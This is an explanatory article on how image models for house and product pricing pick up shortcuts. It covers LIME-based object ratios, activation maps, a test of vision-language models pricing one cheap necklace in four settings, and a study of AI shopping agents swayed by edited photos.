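LIME first divides the photo into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. It then makes many copies of the photo and greys out a random selection of patches in each. It runs the model on every copy and records the output, such as the probability that the house belongs in the top fifth. Finally, it fits a linear formula that predicts this output from the visible patches:

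g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

Here zₖ is 1 if patch k is visible and 0 if it is grey. LIME chooses the weights w to minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over all the copies, f(z) is the model's actual output for a copy, and π(z) is a number that gives more influence to copies that are closer to the original. If a patch on a car has a weight of 0.15, showing that patch raises the probability by about 15 percentage points, according to the linear formula. To keep the result readable, LIME reports only a few of the most important patches. Wan and Lindenthal set the limit at five.

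LIME is more likely than the sliding-window test to detect reliance on something that appears in several places, because its copies of the photo hide many patches at once.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. They chose 20 training photos of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow.

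At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, only 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. So LIME can help people notice a shortcut when the classifier relies on almost nothing else. Shortcuts are harder to notice in a price classifier that uses windows, brickwork and cars together.

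The same paper describes a classifier that learned its shortcuts from ordinary data. It sorted posts from two online discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. Its accuracy was 94.0% on posts held back for testing, but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that it was using words such as "Posting", which appeared in the posts' headers and had nothing to do with religion. After the researchers removed many such words and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. A developer who looked only at accuracy on the posts would have kept the original classifier, which did worse on the web pages, as in the hypothetical market with white backgrounds.

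LIME can't detect every kind of shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photos "retro". The brown tint covers the whole photo, so the presence or absence of particular patches doesn't explain the prediction. The same would be true of a price model that responded to sunlight or camera sharpness.

### From patches to a ratio

A LIME explanation covers one photo, and nobody wants to inspect 2,791 of them. Wan and Lindenthal automated the inspection with a second network that finds objects and draws a rectangle around each one. For each type of object, they calculated

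score = (decisive area on the object) / (total decisive area)

ratio = score / (object's share of the whole photo)

where the decisive area is the area of the patches that LIME selects. If these patches fell at random, the ratio would be about 1. The researchers interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that the classifier is using that type of object, and one below 1 as a sign that it isn't.

Suppose a photo consists of 100 equal squares. The house fills 60, a tree 15 and a car 8. LIME's decisive patches cover 20 squares, with 13 on the house, 1 on the tree and 3 on the car. The car's score is its share of the patches, 3/20 = 0.15, and its ratio is that score divided by its share of the photo, 0.15/0.08 = 1.88. The house has a score of 0.65 and a ratio of 1.08, and the tree has a score of 0.05 and a ratio of 0.33. The car has the highest ratio even though the patches cover more than four times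 as many squares on the house.

Wan and Lindenthal found the following ratios. The last column is for a second price classifier, which they trained on the residuals of a regression that already included architectural style.

| Object | Building-age classifier | Price classifier | Price classifier, style already included |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Window | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
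| Door | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| Tree | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Car | 1.17 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

The last two columns are a useful check on the method. Windows and doors reveal a building's style, so a classifier should rely on them less once the regression has accounted for style. Their ratios did fall, while the ratio for cars stayed the same, so the test seems to respond to changes in what a classifier uses.

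Cars had the highest ratio for the price classifier, but they didn't necessarily affect its output most. The researchers give the underlying scores only for the building-age classifier, where 80% of the decisive area was on the house, 9% on trees and 5% on cars. If cars took up a similar share of the price classifier's photos, their ratio of 1.63 would mean that roughly 7% of its decisive area was on cars.

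### How much weight the ratios can bear

The ratio for cars varied widely between photos, with a standard deviation of 1.82 and an average of 1.63. A ratio can't be negative, so the price classifier's decisive patches probably missed the car in many photos and covered much of it in others. The average is more certain. It seems to be based on about 500 photos, judging by the standard error that Wan and Lindenthal report for the difference between their two price classifiers, and assuming they treated the two sets of ratios as independent. The average would then have a standard error of about 0.08, so the true value is very unlikely to be 1.

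It is less clear that cars matter more for price than for building age, because the researchers seem to have averaged the two sets of ratios differently. For postwar buildings, the building-age ratio of 1.080 is the average score (0.690) divided by the average share of the photo (0.639). The ratios for the price classifier come with standard deviations, which suggests that the researchers calculated a ratio for each photo and averaged them. The two methods can give very different answers. If a car fills 2% of one photo and 10% of another, and accounts for 6% and 8% of the decisive areas, the individual ratios are 3 and 0.8, which average 1.9. Dividing the average score of 7% by the average share of 6% gives only 1.17.

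The researchers also expected trees to matter more for price, and they count 0.81 against 0.79 as support. This difference is too small to show much, even without the averaging problem. By their own rule, both classifiers neglected trees. However, a large tree can have a low ratio because a classifier needs only a small part of it to recognise a leafy street.

The result also depends on the number of patches. For one interwar house, the top five patches covered parts of the roof, a window, a door and a car in front. When the researchers limited LIME to three, the roof and the car remained. A single patch would have covered only the roof and missed the car. With a very large number, the patches would cover the whole photo and every ratio would be close to 1. Wan and Lindenthal suggest starting with as many patches as there are types of object, but they describe the choice as trial and error.

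LIME can also give different results each time it runs on the same photo. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists this instability among five common problems with the method. It happens because LIME randomly chooses which patches to hide (*Green LIME*, 2025), so each run fits its formula to different copies of the photo. One way to measure it is to run LIME several times and calculate how well the patch rankings agree, as in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026).

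The instability may be modest if the patches stay the same. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten runs on each of 100 images, with an average agreement of 0.889 between the rankings of the top ten patches, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over hundreds of house photos would also cancel much of the random error, but it wouldn't remove a consistent bias, such as one caused by the classifier never having seen houses with grey holes in them.

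The test also covers only the objects someone has thought to list. Wan and Lindenthal measured houses, windows, doors, trees and cars, so their test gives no separate ratio for reliance on the sky or the road surface. Researchers disagree about how well explanation methods in general reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that they may do this poorly, while *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some may work.

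### Sign of wealth or shortcut

Wan and Lindenthal had expected cars to be informative about house prices because a household's wealth affects both its car and its house. They write that the price classifier relied on such indirect cues "just as we hoped". In their view, the classifier was behaving much as an expert would.

They treated the same cue as a flaw in the building-age classifier. It classified one postwar building correctly mainly because of the roof of a passing black car. To test whether cars were irrelevant, they compared correct and incorrect predictions. Cars accounted for 4.9% of the decisive area when the classifier was right and 6.1% when it was wrong. They concluded that cars were a distraction and that developers should adjust the model. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since the difference is about one percentage point and a regression that included all five types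 of object found no significant effect of cars.

The paper doesn't report the same comparison for the price classifier. Without it, the main reason to think cars are useful for pricing is that estate agents use them. That is a reasonable starting point, but the ratio doesn't show that the classifier uses cars the way agents do.

The ratio doesn't show whether cars raise or lower the predicted price, because LIME selects patches that support whichever fifth the classifier predicts. A car patch could be evidence for the top fifth in one photo and for the bottom fifth in another. The ratio also doesn't distinguish a new Mercedes from an old van. The classifier might be using cars as a sign of off-street parking, which comes with the house and adds to its value. The rectangles around the cars can include some of the driveway, which makes this harder to rule out.

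Another difficulty is that the photo may have been taken years after the sale. Google launched Street View in 2007, so its photo of a house that last sold in 1998 shows whatever was parked there at least nine years later. The car may be a sign of what the buyers could afford if they still live there, but not if they have rented the house out.

Cars also have less left to explain because the regression already includes a term for each district, and a district typically has only 400 to 1,200 households. These terms remove the average difference between rich and poor districts before the classifier processes any photos. Cars would therefore be useful only if they revealed differences between streets or households within a district.

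Even if cars do help predict house prices, a lender might object to a valuation that depends on them. A bank that accepts a house as security wants to know how much it would sell for if the borrower stopped paying, and by then the borrower's car would be gone. The bank has less reason to object to the neighbours' cars, which would probably still be there. But the ratio combines all the cars in the photo, so it doesn't separate the borrower's from the neighbours'.

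Cars can also stop being a reliable guide to house prices. If a city bans parking on a street and plants trees there instead, the houses might become more valuable while the cars disappear from the photos. A seller could also borrow a better car for the day the listing photos are taken. In either case, the classifier would be relying on a shortcut, even if cars had predicted prices very well in the training data.

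Some cues may be unacceptable even if they are reliable. A parked car is partly a sign of the residents' income, and other details of a street may be related to their ethnicity or age. Wan and Lindenthal suggest that their test could also check whether a model uses information it is not permitted to use. In the later journal version, *Testing machine learning systems in real estate* (2023), they ask how practitioners can make sure such systems don't break the law.

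More training data of the same kind probably wouldn't change what a classifier uses. When the researchers doubled the building-age classifier's training set from 1,950 to 3,900 photos, its accuracy improved but most of the scores barely moved. In at least one case, zooming in corrected an error. The classifier mistook a Georgian building for a Victorian one when the photo included a neighbouring wall and a cloudy sky, but got it right once the researchers cropped the photo more tightly. But the same crop might remove surroundings that a price model is meant to use.

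A more direct test would be to remove the car from each photo, fill in the road behind it, and run the price classifier again. The average change in predicted price, in pounds, would measure the car's effect. Replacing the car with a cheaper or more expensive one would give a swap ratio. Wan and Lindenthal report neither test.

### Trees, neighbours and sky in Philadelphia

*Visual Interpretability of Image-based Real Estate Appraisal* (Kucklick, 2022) studied 62,641 family homes in Philadelphia with a different method, which does show whether part of a photo raises or lowers the predicted value. It trained networks to predict a home's value from a street-level photo alone, then used a linear regression to combine each network's estimate with listed details such as living area, age, condition and zip code. The values were the city's appraisals, not sale prices, so the networks learned to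 imitate the appraisals, including any mistakes in them.

The best network reduced the root-mean-square error from $33,413 to $31,586, or about 5.4%. Two versions of an older design, VGG-16, gave no real improvement. The best network's improvement was also smaller than the standard deviation of the error for the regression without photos, which was about $2,900 across five rounds of testing.

To see what the networks were using, Kucklick drew regression activation maps. Near the end of such a network, the photo has become a set of K coarse grids, each of which records how strongly one feature appears at each position. The network averages every grid over its Z positions and adds up the averages with learned weights:

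ŷ = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ gₖ(i, j)

The map simply does this addition before the averaging:

G(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ gₖ(i, j)

The network's prediction is therefore the average of G over the whole photo, and each position contributes a positive or negative amount to it. These contributions can be calculated without hiding any part of the photo. However, the grid values at one position can depend on a wide area of the original photo, so a patch of sky may be highlighted partly because of the roof beside it.

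In Kucklick's examples, street trees and a front lawn raised the estimate, and neighbouring houses in poor condition lowered it. Buyers would care about these things. But some maps also highlighted cars or the sky, and Kucklick suggests that the networks had learned noise.

If the camera car photographed a whole neighbourhood on one afternoon, all its houses would have similar clouds above them. A network could then use the sky to recognise the neighbourhood and so predict the value of its houses. As with the car dealer's showroom floor, a random split would not expose this. This is speculation, but Kucklick trained the networks to predict the entire value from the photo, so any clue to the location would help. In Cambridge, the researchers first removed average differences between districts, so recognising a district would have helped less.

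Kucklick also checked that the maps reflected what the networks had learned, rather than just outlining whatever was prominent in a photo. The maps changed sharply when he replaced the learned weights with random ones, and they looked different for networks trained on shuffled prices. These checks don't show that the sky is a sensible guide to value. Kucklick also describes selected examples without counting objects across the dataset, so it's unclear how often the networks relied on trees, cars or clouds.

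Nordstrom, Nordstrom and Webb (2024), in *Using Images as Covariates*, collected front photos of 6,887 detached homes in Toronto. Besides using general image features, they recorded how many of each type of object, including cars, trees and snow, appeared in a photo and how much of it each type filled. Predictions based on these counts and areas alone seem to have explained only about 2% to 5% of the variation in prices, compared with 26% for predictions that used all the image features. So knowing that a photo contains two cars and a tree may not help much in predicting the price, although the kind of car could still matter.

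Adding the photos to Toronto's detailed listing data reduced the mean squared error by 3%, which is only about a 1.5% reduction in root-mean-square error. The Toronto regression already included bedrooms, bathrooms and basement finish. Photos helped more in Cambridge, perhaps partly because the regression there included none of these.

### Whether a better photo raises the price

Nordstrom and colleagues say they make no claims about whether a photo's content affects the price. Naumzik and Feuerriegel (2020), in *One Picture Is Worth a Thousand Words?*, tried to estimate that effect using more than 20,000 online property listings. As in Cambridge, they started with a hedonic regression and trained a network to predict its residuals from the photos. They found that image content explained a large part of the variation in prices, even after they controlled for location and common apartment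 characteristics.

This alone doesn't show that photos affect prices. A renovated apartment looks better in photos and is also worth more, so good photos would go with high prices even if buyers never looked at them. To separate the effect of the photos from the effect of the apartment's condition, the researchers used *instrumental variables*, which change the photo but have no other connection to the price.

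For example, suppose a letting agency has two photographers and assigns them to apartments at random. The better photographer's pictures score half a standard deviation higher on some measure of image quality, and the apartments fetch 1% more. The random assignment means that the apartments themselves are similar on average, so the difference in price must come from the photos. The estimated effect is

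(difference in price) / (difference in image quality) = 1% / 0.5 = 2% per standard deviation.

The calculation would fail if the agency gave its best apartments to the better photographer, because the photographer would then also be linked to the price through the quality of the apartment. Any estimate that relies on an instrument can fail in this way.

Naumzik and Feuerriegel conclude that images have a causal effect on price. They calculate that a better image corresponds to the same change in price as about 2,856 extra words of description. If they are right, a listing's appearance helps determine its price, so a model that predicts listing prices has some reason to respond to it. The argument doesn't easily apply to the Cambridge photos, because they came from Google rather than the seller, and a car in a Street View photo is unlikely to persuade anyone to pay more.

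A causal effect on buyers also differs from a model's reliance on the photo. In the example with two photographers, suppose that across all listings, apartments with photos one standard deviation better cost 10% more, mostly because they are nicer apartments. A model trained on those listings could learn the 10% difference and predict prices well. If an owner hired a better photographer and changed nothing else, the model might raise its estimate by 10%, while buyers would pay only 2% more. The instrument can be used to estimate the 2% effect on buyers, but measuring the model's 10% response would require testing the model itself with two photos of the same apartment.

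## One necklace priced in four settings by vision-language models

Lee ran this kind of test on a chunky gold-tone necklace that cost $2.43 on the discount shopping site Temu, keeping the necklace the same and changing everything around it. In one photo, a person wears it with a tailored blazer in front of a wood-panelled wall. Another shows the same person at a party with club lighting, and a third shows them in a recycling yard, wearing a backwards cap and an open flannel shirt over tie-dye. The fourth is a flat-lay, which shows the necklace on its own.

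Lee tested six general-purpose models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and its much older GPT-4o, Grok 4.5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The basic request was to look at the jewellery and give the necklace's estimated price, a price range, the material and a confidence level. Lee ran 1,164 sessions on 25 and 26 July 2026, about ten for each combination of model, photo and wording. In 886 of them, the model received only one photo or description, so it had no earlier estimate to be consistent with.

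Only four models produced enough estimates from photos to compare. DeepSeek V4 Pro received only text, and GPT-4o refused to give a price for 87 of 110 image prompts. Newer models have since succeeded the ones in the study, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and Grok 4.7 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*), and the results may not hold for them.

### Four models, four patterns

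The prices below are geometric means. Because there is only one necklace, each swap ratio averages over repeated runs of the model rather than over different items.

| Model | Formal | Party | Yard | Flat-lay | Formal ÷ flat-lay | Formal ÷ yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $62 | $29 | $19 | $19 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.6 | $61 | $129 | $46 | $31 | 1.96 | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.5 | $62 | $45 | $50 | $33 | 1.87 | 1.23 |
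| Kimi K3 | $104 | $50 | $29 | $46 | 2.28 | 3.57 |

All four models gave a higher price for the formal photo than for the flat-lay. Pricing a necklace by how rich its wearer looks would explain Claude's and Kimi's answers fairly well, though it may not explain all four models' answers. Both Claude and Kimi gave the formal photo the highest price and the party photo the second highest, and Kimi priced the necklace lower in the yard than in the flat-lay, where no one wears it.

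It doesn't fit GPT-5.6, which gave its highest price at the party, about 4.1 times its flat-lay price. That increase was larger than formal wear produced in any model. Grok's estimates rose whenever a person was in the photo, but they hardly depended on the person's clothes. Its formal-to-yard ratio of 1.23 has a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.78, so there may be no difference between the two.

Lee attributes most of Grok's increase to the presence of a person, but a person also shows how big the necklace is. A chain that might look delicate on a plain surface is obviously chunky around a neck. Some of the price gap between the worn and flat photos could therefore be a response to the necklace itself. Comparing the formal photo with the yard photo mostly avoids this problem, because the necklace is worn in both.

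### Where "43 times" comes from

Kimi's average estimate for the formal photo was $103.90, which is 42.8 times what the necklace cost. Lee had publicised this earlier as a "43×" figure, but now advises against using it to measure the effect of the setting, because it combines two quite different things:

103.9 / 2.43 = (45.5 / 2.43) × (103.9 / 45.5) = 18.7 × 2.28 = 42.8

The first factor is Kimi's estimate when the photo had no person in it, divided by the price on the receipt. Only the second factor, 2.28, is the effect of replacing the flat-lay with the formal photo.

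Kimi's flat-lay estimate was 18.7 times the receipt price, but part of that gap isn't error, because a photo can't show that a necklace came from Temu. Lee estimates that a chain like this would normally sell for $15 to $40. The geometric midpoint of that range is about $24.50, which is 10.1 times the receipt price, and Kimi's estimate was 1.86 times the midpoint. The difference between Temu's price and an ordinary shop's is therefore the largest factor in the "43 times". Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok stayed within the $15 to $40 range in every flat-lay session, while Kimi did so in 10% of them.

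Dividing by the receipt price can also make the model that is more sensitive to formal wear look less sensitive. Claude's formal estimate was about 26 times the receipt price, compared with 43 times for Kimi. But Claude's baseline estimate was 7.8 times the receipt price, and formal wear multiplied it by 3.30, a larger factor than Kimi's.

### Descriptions without photos

Lee also replaced the three photos of the wearer with written descriptions of the clothes and settings. All six models priced the necklace at least twice as high with the formal description as with the yard description.

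| Model | Formal description | Yard description | Ratio from text | Ratio from photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $46 | $19 | 2.44 | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.6 | $123 | $32 | 3.86 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | $97 | $25 | 3.89 | – |
| Grok 4.5 | $63 | $24 | 2.57 | 1.23 |
| Kimi K3 | $84 | $30 | 2.79 | 3.57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40 | $18 | 2.24 | – |

So the effect doesn't require an image. Lee suggests that the models associate words for high status with high prices, and that this association is more in the language model than in the part that processes images. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, relies on a similar idea when it advises jewellery brands to mention engagements and anniversaries "to give models the context they need to infer value". This advice suggests that some sellers will try to exploit the association if it exists.

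The two descriptions differed in jewelry as well as in clothing and setting. The formal one mentioned a "chunky gold-tone chain-link necklace and drop earrings", while the yard one mentioned hoop earrings. Some of the difference in price could come from the jewelry.

A model that can't see the necklace also has little other evidence of its price, so using the setting may be sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gold-coloured necklace is either a $20 fashion piece or a $200 designer piece, and that designer pieces make up 40% of those worn with blazers but 10% of those worn in recycling yards. The average price is then 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20 = $92 with a blazer and 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 20 = $38 in the yard. An appraiser who knew nothing else about the necklace would be right to give estimates with a formal-to-yard ratio of 2.4, about the same as Claude's.

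If this explanation is right, seeing the necklace clearly should bring the ratio closer to 1. As expected, the ratios for GPT-5.6 and Grok were much lower with photos than with text. Claude's and Kimi's were higher with photos, which is harder to explain, unless the photos conveyed the setting more vividly than a sentence did.

Lee concludes that cropping the photo or masking the person would not address the problem, but the text results aren't enough to support this. If a model raises its price because it recognises a blazer, cropping out the blazer should remove that cue, wherever in the model the association lies. The study's code includes a condition with cropped photos, but it was never run.

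However, the text results suggest that cropping may not be enough. If a listing's description mentions a gala or a boardroom, the model would still receive those words. Even a tight crop around a necklace will also usually include some of the collar.

### Telling the models to ignore the clothes

In another set of sessions, Lee told the models to disregard clothing and setting. Claude's formal-to-yard ratio fell by about 23%, from 3.32 to 2.58 (95% interval for the reduction, 9% to 35%). The changes in the other three models could be due to chance: Kimi's ratio fell from 3.57 to 3.02, Grok's fell from 1.23 to 0.94, and GPT-5.6's rose from 1.33 to 1.52.

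The instruction may also work on models other than Claude. Grok's ratio fell by about the same percentage as Claude's, but its estimates varied so much from session to session that the interval runs from a 55% fall to a 32% rise. With ten sessions per photo, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

Whether the models made a mistake depends on the instruction. A model asked only for a price can reasonably treat a blazer as evidence about the necklace, as in the example with designer jewellery. When Claude was told to ignore the clothing and setting, its estimate should not have depended on them, but it still priced the necklace more than two and a half times higher in the formal photo. The pose or the way the light fell on the metal, which the instruction didn't clearly cover, might explain some of the remaining difference, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

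Other instructions might work better. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a study of spurious correlations in vision-language models, includes a prompt that asks the model to describe potentially spurious features and then answer without them. Describing these features might help a pricing model give them less weight, or it might make them more prominent.

Lee also told the models where the photo came from. GPT-5.6's estimates were 34% higher when the photo was said to come from "a company website" than from "a personal social media account", but the interval runs from no difference to 78% higher. The other models showed no clear difference either. These comparisons pooled the formal and party photos, and GPT-5.6 had priced one at twice the other, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

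### Two photos in one conversation

In the remaining 278 sessions, Claude, GPT-5.6 or GPT-4o saw two photos in the same conversation, and the prices differed much less than in separate sessions. Claude's formal-to-yard price ratio fell from 3.32 to 1.48, and GPT-5.6's fell from 1.33 to 1.10. Claude priced the formal and party photos almost identically, although its formal price had been about twice its party price in separate sessions.

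One explanation is anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls later estimates towards it. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found anchoring in simulated negotiations between language models, where a high opening offer from the seller led to a higher final price. A model's own first estimate might have a similar effect on its later ones.

Another explanation is that the models recognised that both photos showed the same necklace. GPT-5.6 may have done so, since it said the object was the same in 49 of 62 sessions. Claude answered "no" in 11 of its 24 sessions and "cannot determine" in the other 13, so recognition is a poor explanation for its more consistent prices. Lee declines to interpret the smaller ratios because there were few sessions for each order of photos. Still, anyone who tests a model by showing it both photos in one conversation could seriously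 underestimate how much the setting affects its price for a single listing.

### What the models said about their own estimates

After each estimate in the single-photo sessions, Lee asked which visual cues the model had relied on, then searched the answers for words about clothing, setting and lighting. Such words appeared in 98% of Claude's answers, 96% of Kimi's, 80% of Grok's and 72% of GPT-5.6's. But they also appeared in 40% to 90% of the answers about the flat-lay, which shows no clothing, partly because the search counted words such as "background". A model may also mention the background without having used it to estimate the price.

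The last question in the two-photo sessions was whether the model would have given a different number if the person had been dressed differently. Claude answered yes in all 24 sessions, GPT-5.6 in 43 of 62 and GPT-4o in 34 of 192. These differences are weak evidence about candour, because by then the models had learned the true prices and that the necklace was the same, which made "yes" the obvious answer. GPT-4o had also refused to price the first photo in most of its sessions, so it often had no number to change.

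Separate evidence indicates that a model can describe a bias fluently and still be bad at the task. For *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Lee asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. When DeepSeek V4 saw the answers without context, it was right 23% of the time, below the one in three expected from guessing, and its average confidence was 88%. After it was told who wrote each answer, it mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations. A pricing tool whose explanations mention the influence of clothing could be just as unreliable, so it's better to measure that influence by swapping the photo.

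### One photo for each setting

The main weakness of the necklace study is that it has only one photo of each setting. Ten sessions with the same photo show how consistently a model prices that photo, but not whether a different blazer, wall or wearer would have the same effect. Running more sessions wouldn't help. The intervals and p-values account only for variation between sessions.

Within those limits, the main result is fairly solid. Lee reports 12 comparisons between pairs of settings without correcting for their number. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The increase from flat-lay to formal meets this threshold in all four models, though only narrowly in Kimi (p = 0.004). GPT-5.6's formal-to-yard difference does not meet it (p = 0.013). Lee did not register the comparisons in advance and describes all of them as exploratory. GPT-5.6 gave only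 seven usable prices for the formal photo, and the failures may not have been random.

The photos differ in several ways at once, so they can't show how much of the effect is due to the clothes. The party photo has different lighting as well as a different setting, and GPT-5.6 might have been responding to the chain's gleam. Lee proposes repeating the study with the same scene, pose and lighting, changing only the clothing.

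*StylisticBias* (2026) ran a similar test on judgments about people. It changed one visual attribute at a time while keeping the person's identity the same, across six models and 25 kinds of social judgment. A few cues, especially fashion, facial hair and makeup, had most of the influence, and the effects were strongest for judgments about style and socioeconomic status. It remains unclear how much a model's impression of the wearer affects the price it predicts for a necklace.

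Psychologists call this kind of carry-over the *halo effect*, in which a single impression, such as that someone is attractive, influences unrelated judgments. Edward Thorndike identified it in people in 1920, and Oliver (2026) reports in *How AI Sees Us* that multimodal AI models also show it when they rate attractive faces. Lee interprets the necklace results the same way but had no human participants estimate the prices. A jeweller who saw only the four photos might have been swayed just as much, or might have recognised a cheap chain immediately. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether replacing a human appraiser with one of these models would make the problem worse.

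### Whether this is a shortcut

As with the white backgrounds in the hypothetical market, the models' prices changed with the surroundings while the item stayed the same. Vision-language models seem to pick up associations between objects that often appear together. *SpurLens* (2025) searches for these associations in object recognition, such as fountain pens with ink bottles and baby pacifiers with teething toys.

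But the evidence for a learned shortcut is weaker here than it could be for a model trained only to predict prices. The developers of such a model can check how settings correlate with prices in their training photos, and retrain it on different photos to see whether its behaviour changes. A general-purpose model learns from a vast collection of text and images, mostly unrelated to pricing. It might associate blazers with expensive jewellery because of adverts, novels or fashion magazines. Lee shows that the models' prices depend on the photo, but not which correlations in their training data are responsible.

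The disagreement between the models is another reason for caution. If they had all learned the same correlation from the jewellery market, they should have ranked the settings in roughly the same order. With text, they all gave a higher price for formal wear than for the yard. With photos, GPT-5.6 gave the highest price for the party, and Grok's prices barely differed between outfits. The models may share an association between words and prices but respond differently to images, though this is speculation.

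To reduce the background's effect on predicted prices, a company that trains its own model can change the training photos, but one that pays to use someone else's vision-language model can usually change only what it sends, for example by rewording the request, replacing the photo or adding the prices of similar items.

Training a language model for pricing can make it more accurate. *LLP* (2025) trained a fairly small one to price second-hand goods, and its errors were lower than those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training. A photo-based version might not be less sensitive to the setting, however. Training on real listings might weaken a vague association between blazers and wealth, but it could also teach the model exactly how much more sellers with white backgrounds charge.

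A stated estimate also differs from a willingness to pay. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how much more an AI shopper would pay for a product whose listing strongly signaled its popularity with other buyers. For GPT-4o, the premium was about 13%, or $17 on a $130 item. This is far smaller than the effects on the necklace, but the cue and the products were different, and the shopper had actual prices to compare. The models in the necklace study had to come up with a price themselves, which probably let the blazer influence it more.

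## Agents choosing between edited photos of the same product or house

A shopping agent, an AI system that browses and buys for a user, only has to pick one item over another, not estimate a price, and a better photo could change its choice. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine vision-language models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, which chose between products, houses, hotels and job candidates. It used 100 starting images for each of the four tasks, while the necklace study had one photo of each setting.

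### How the experiment worked

The product photos came from Amazon and covered 20 categories. The house photos came from a dataset with known prices, and the researchers kept only houses priced within half a standard deviation of the average so that they would be comparable. The job candidates were computer-generated people.

Google's Nano Banana, an image-editing model, then made new versions of each photo. For a single edit of a product, the researchers told it to make the product more appealing to shoppers without changing the product itself. It could change the background and lighting, or add props and people. The researchers also tried three procedures for repeated editing. Broadly, a language model criticised the current version, the criticism led to new editing instructions, and this repeated for an average of 17 to 30 rounds, depending on the procedure.

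The original photos also went through the editor once, to enlarge them and make them square. This makes it less likely that the models preferred the edited photos because an AI system had processed them.

In the final test, a model saw two photos and chose which item to recommend. The two photos apparently never showed the same item, so an edited photo of one backpack might be paired with the original photo of a different backpack. Since the same items appeared in both original and edited form, differences between the items should roughly cancel out.

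Models often favor whichever image comes first or second, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders. If a model chose a different photo when the order changed, they set that pair aside. This keeps a preference for position from being mistaken for a preference for a photo, but it can also make the preference for a photo look stronger.

Suppose a model picks the edited photo 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, which averages 70%. If the two answers are independent, the model picks the edited photo both times in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs and the original both times in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. After the researchers set aside the other 44%, where the two answers differ, the model picks the edited photo in 48/56, or 86%, of the remaining pairs.

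### Choosing a photo and valuing an item

The models saw no prices and gave none. Cherep and colleagues interpret the choices with a standard formula in which each photo x has a utility U(x), a score for how attractive it makes the option:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b))))

If an agent chooses photo a over photo b 70% of the time, a's utility is higher than b's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This difference isn't in dollars. The better photo is worth $10 to the model if adding $10 to the price of item a would bring the choice back to 50%, or $100 if it would take a $100 increase. An experiment without prices can't distinguish between these cases.

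A tiny difference in value can also decide every choice. If a model values one kettle at $50.10 and another at $50, and always picks the one it values more, it will pick the first 100% of the time, even though the ratio of the two values is only 1.002. So a large shift in choices doesn't imply a swap ratio as large as those for the necklace.

People may not prefer the images that sell for more, either. *Do Transaction Prices Reflect Visual Preference?* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the sale prices of 1,596 art prints with rankings by three people who didn't know the prices. The prints were in sets of six, which gave 3,990 pairs. Prices differed in 24.2% of the pairs, and in those pairs the majority preferred the more expensive print 34.7% of the time.

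The apparent preference for cheaper prints may come from the order of the images, because every set appeared in order of increasing price and people tended to prefer earlier images. The published totals imply that when two prints had the same price, the majority preferred the later one about 34% of the time, so a higher price seems to have made almost no difference. This is uncertain because prints with different prices also tended to be further apart in the order.

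### How much the edits changed the choices

A single edit raised a photo's probability of being selected by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 over the original. With two of the three procedures, repeated editing often added another 0.1 to 0.3. The table shows some results for the researchers' own procedure, averaged over the four tasks.

| Who chose | Original | Single edit | Repeated editing |
|---|---|---|---|
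| Qwen-3-VL 235B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| People | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Each number is a version's average win rate against the other two, so the three numbers in each row add up to about 1.5. An original with a score of 0.29 may have won more than 29% of its contests against single edits and less than 29% against the results of repeated editing.

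Gemini 3 Flash was always the judge during repeated editing, but the edits also worked on the eight other models, so the models apparently share many of these preferences.

The researchers had a language model describe the differences between the original and final photos and group them into themes. In the product photos, the editor had replaced plain backgrounds with furnished rooms, kitchens, gardens and streets. It had also added warm light, props such as plants, and people using the products. In the house photos, it had added a twilight sky, lit windows and lush gardens, and removed power lines, signs and parked cars.

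In the hypothetical market, a model learned to associate white backgrounds with high prices. Here the editing moved products away from plain backgrounds, and the models tended to choose the edited photos. The result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the background, because the edits changed many things at once and the researchers didn't test each theme separately.

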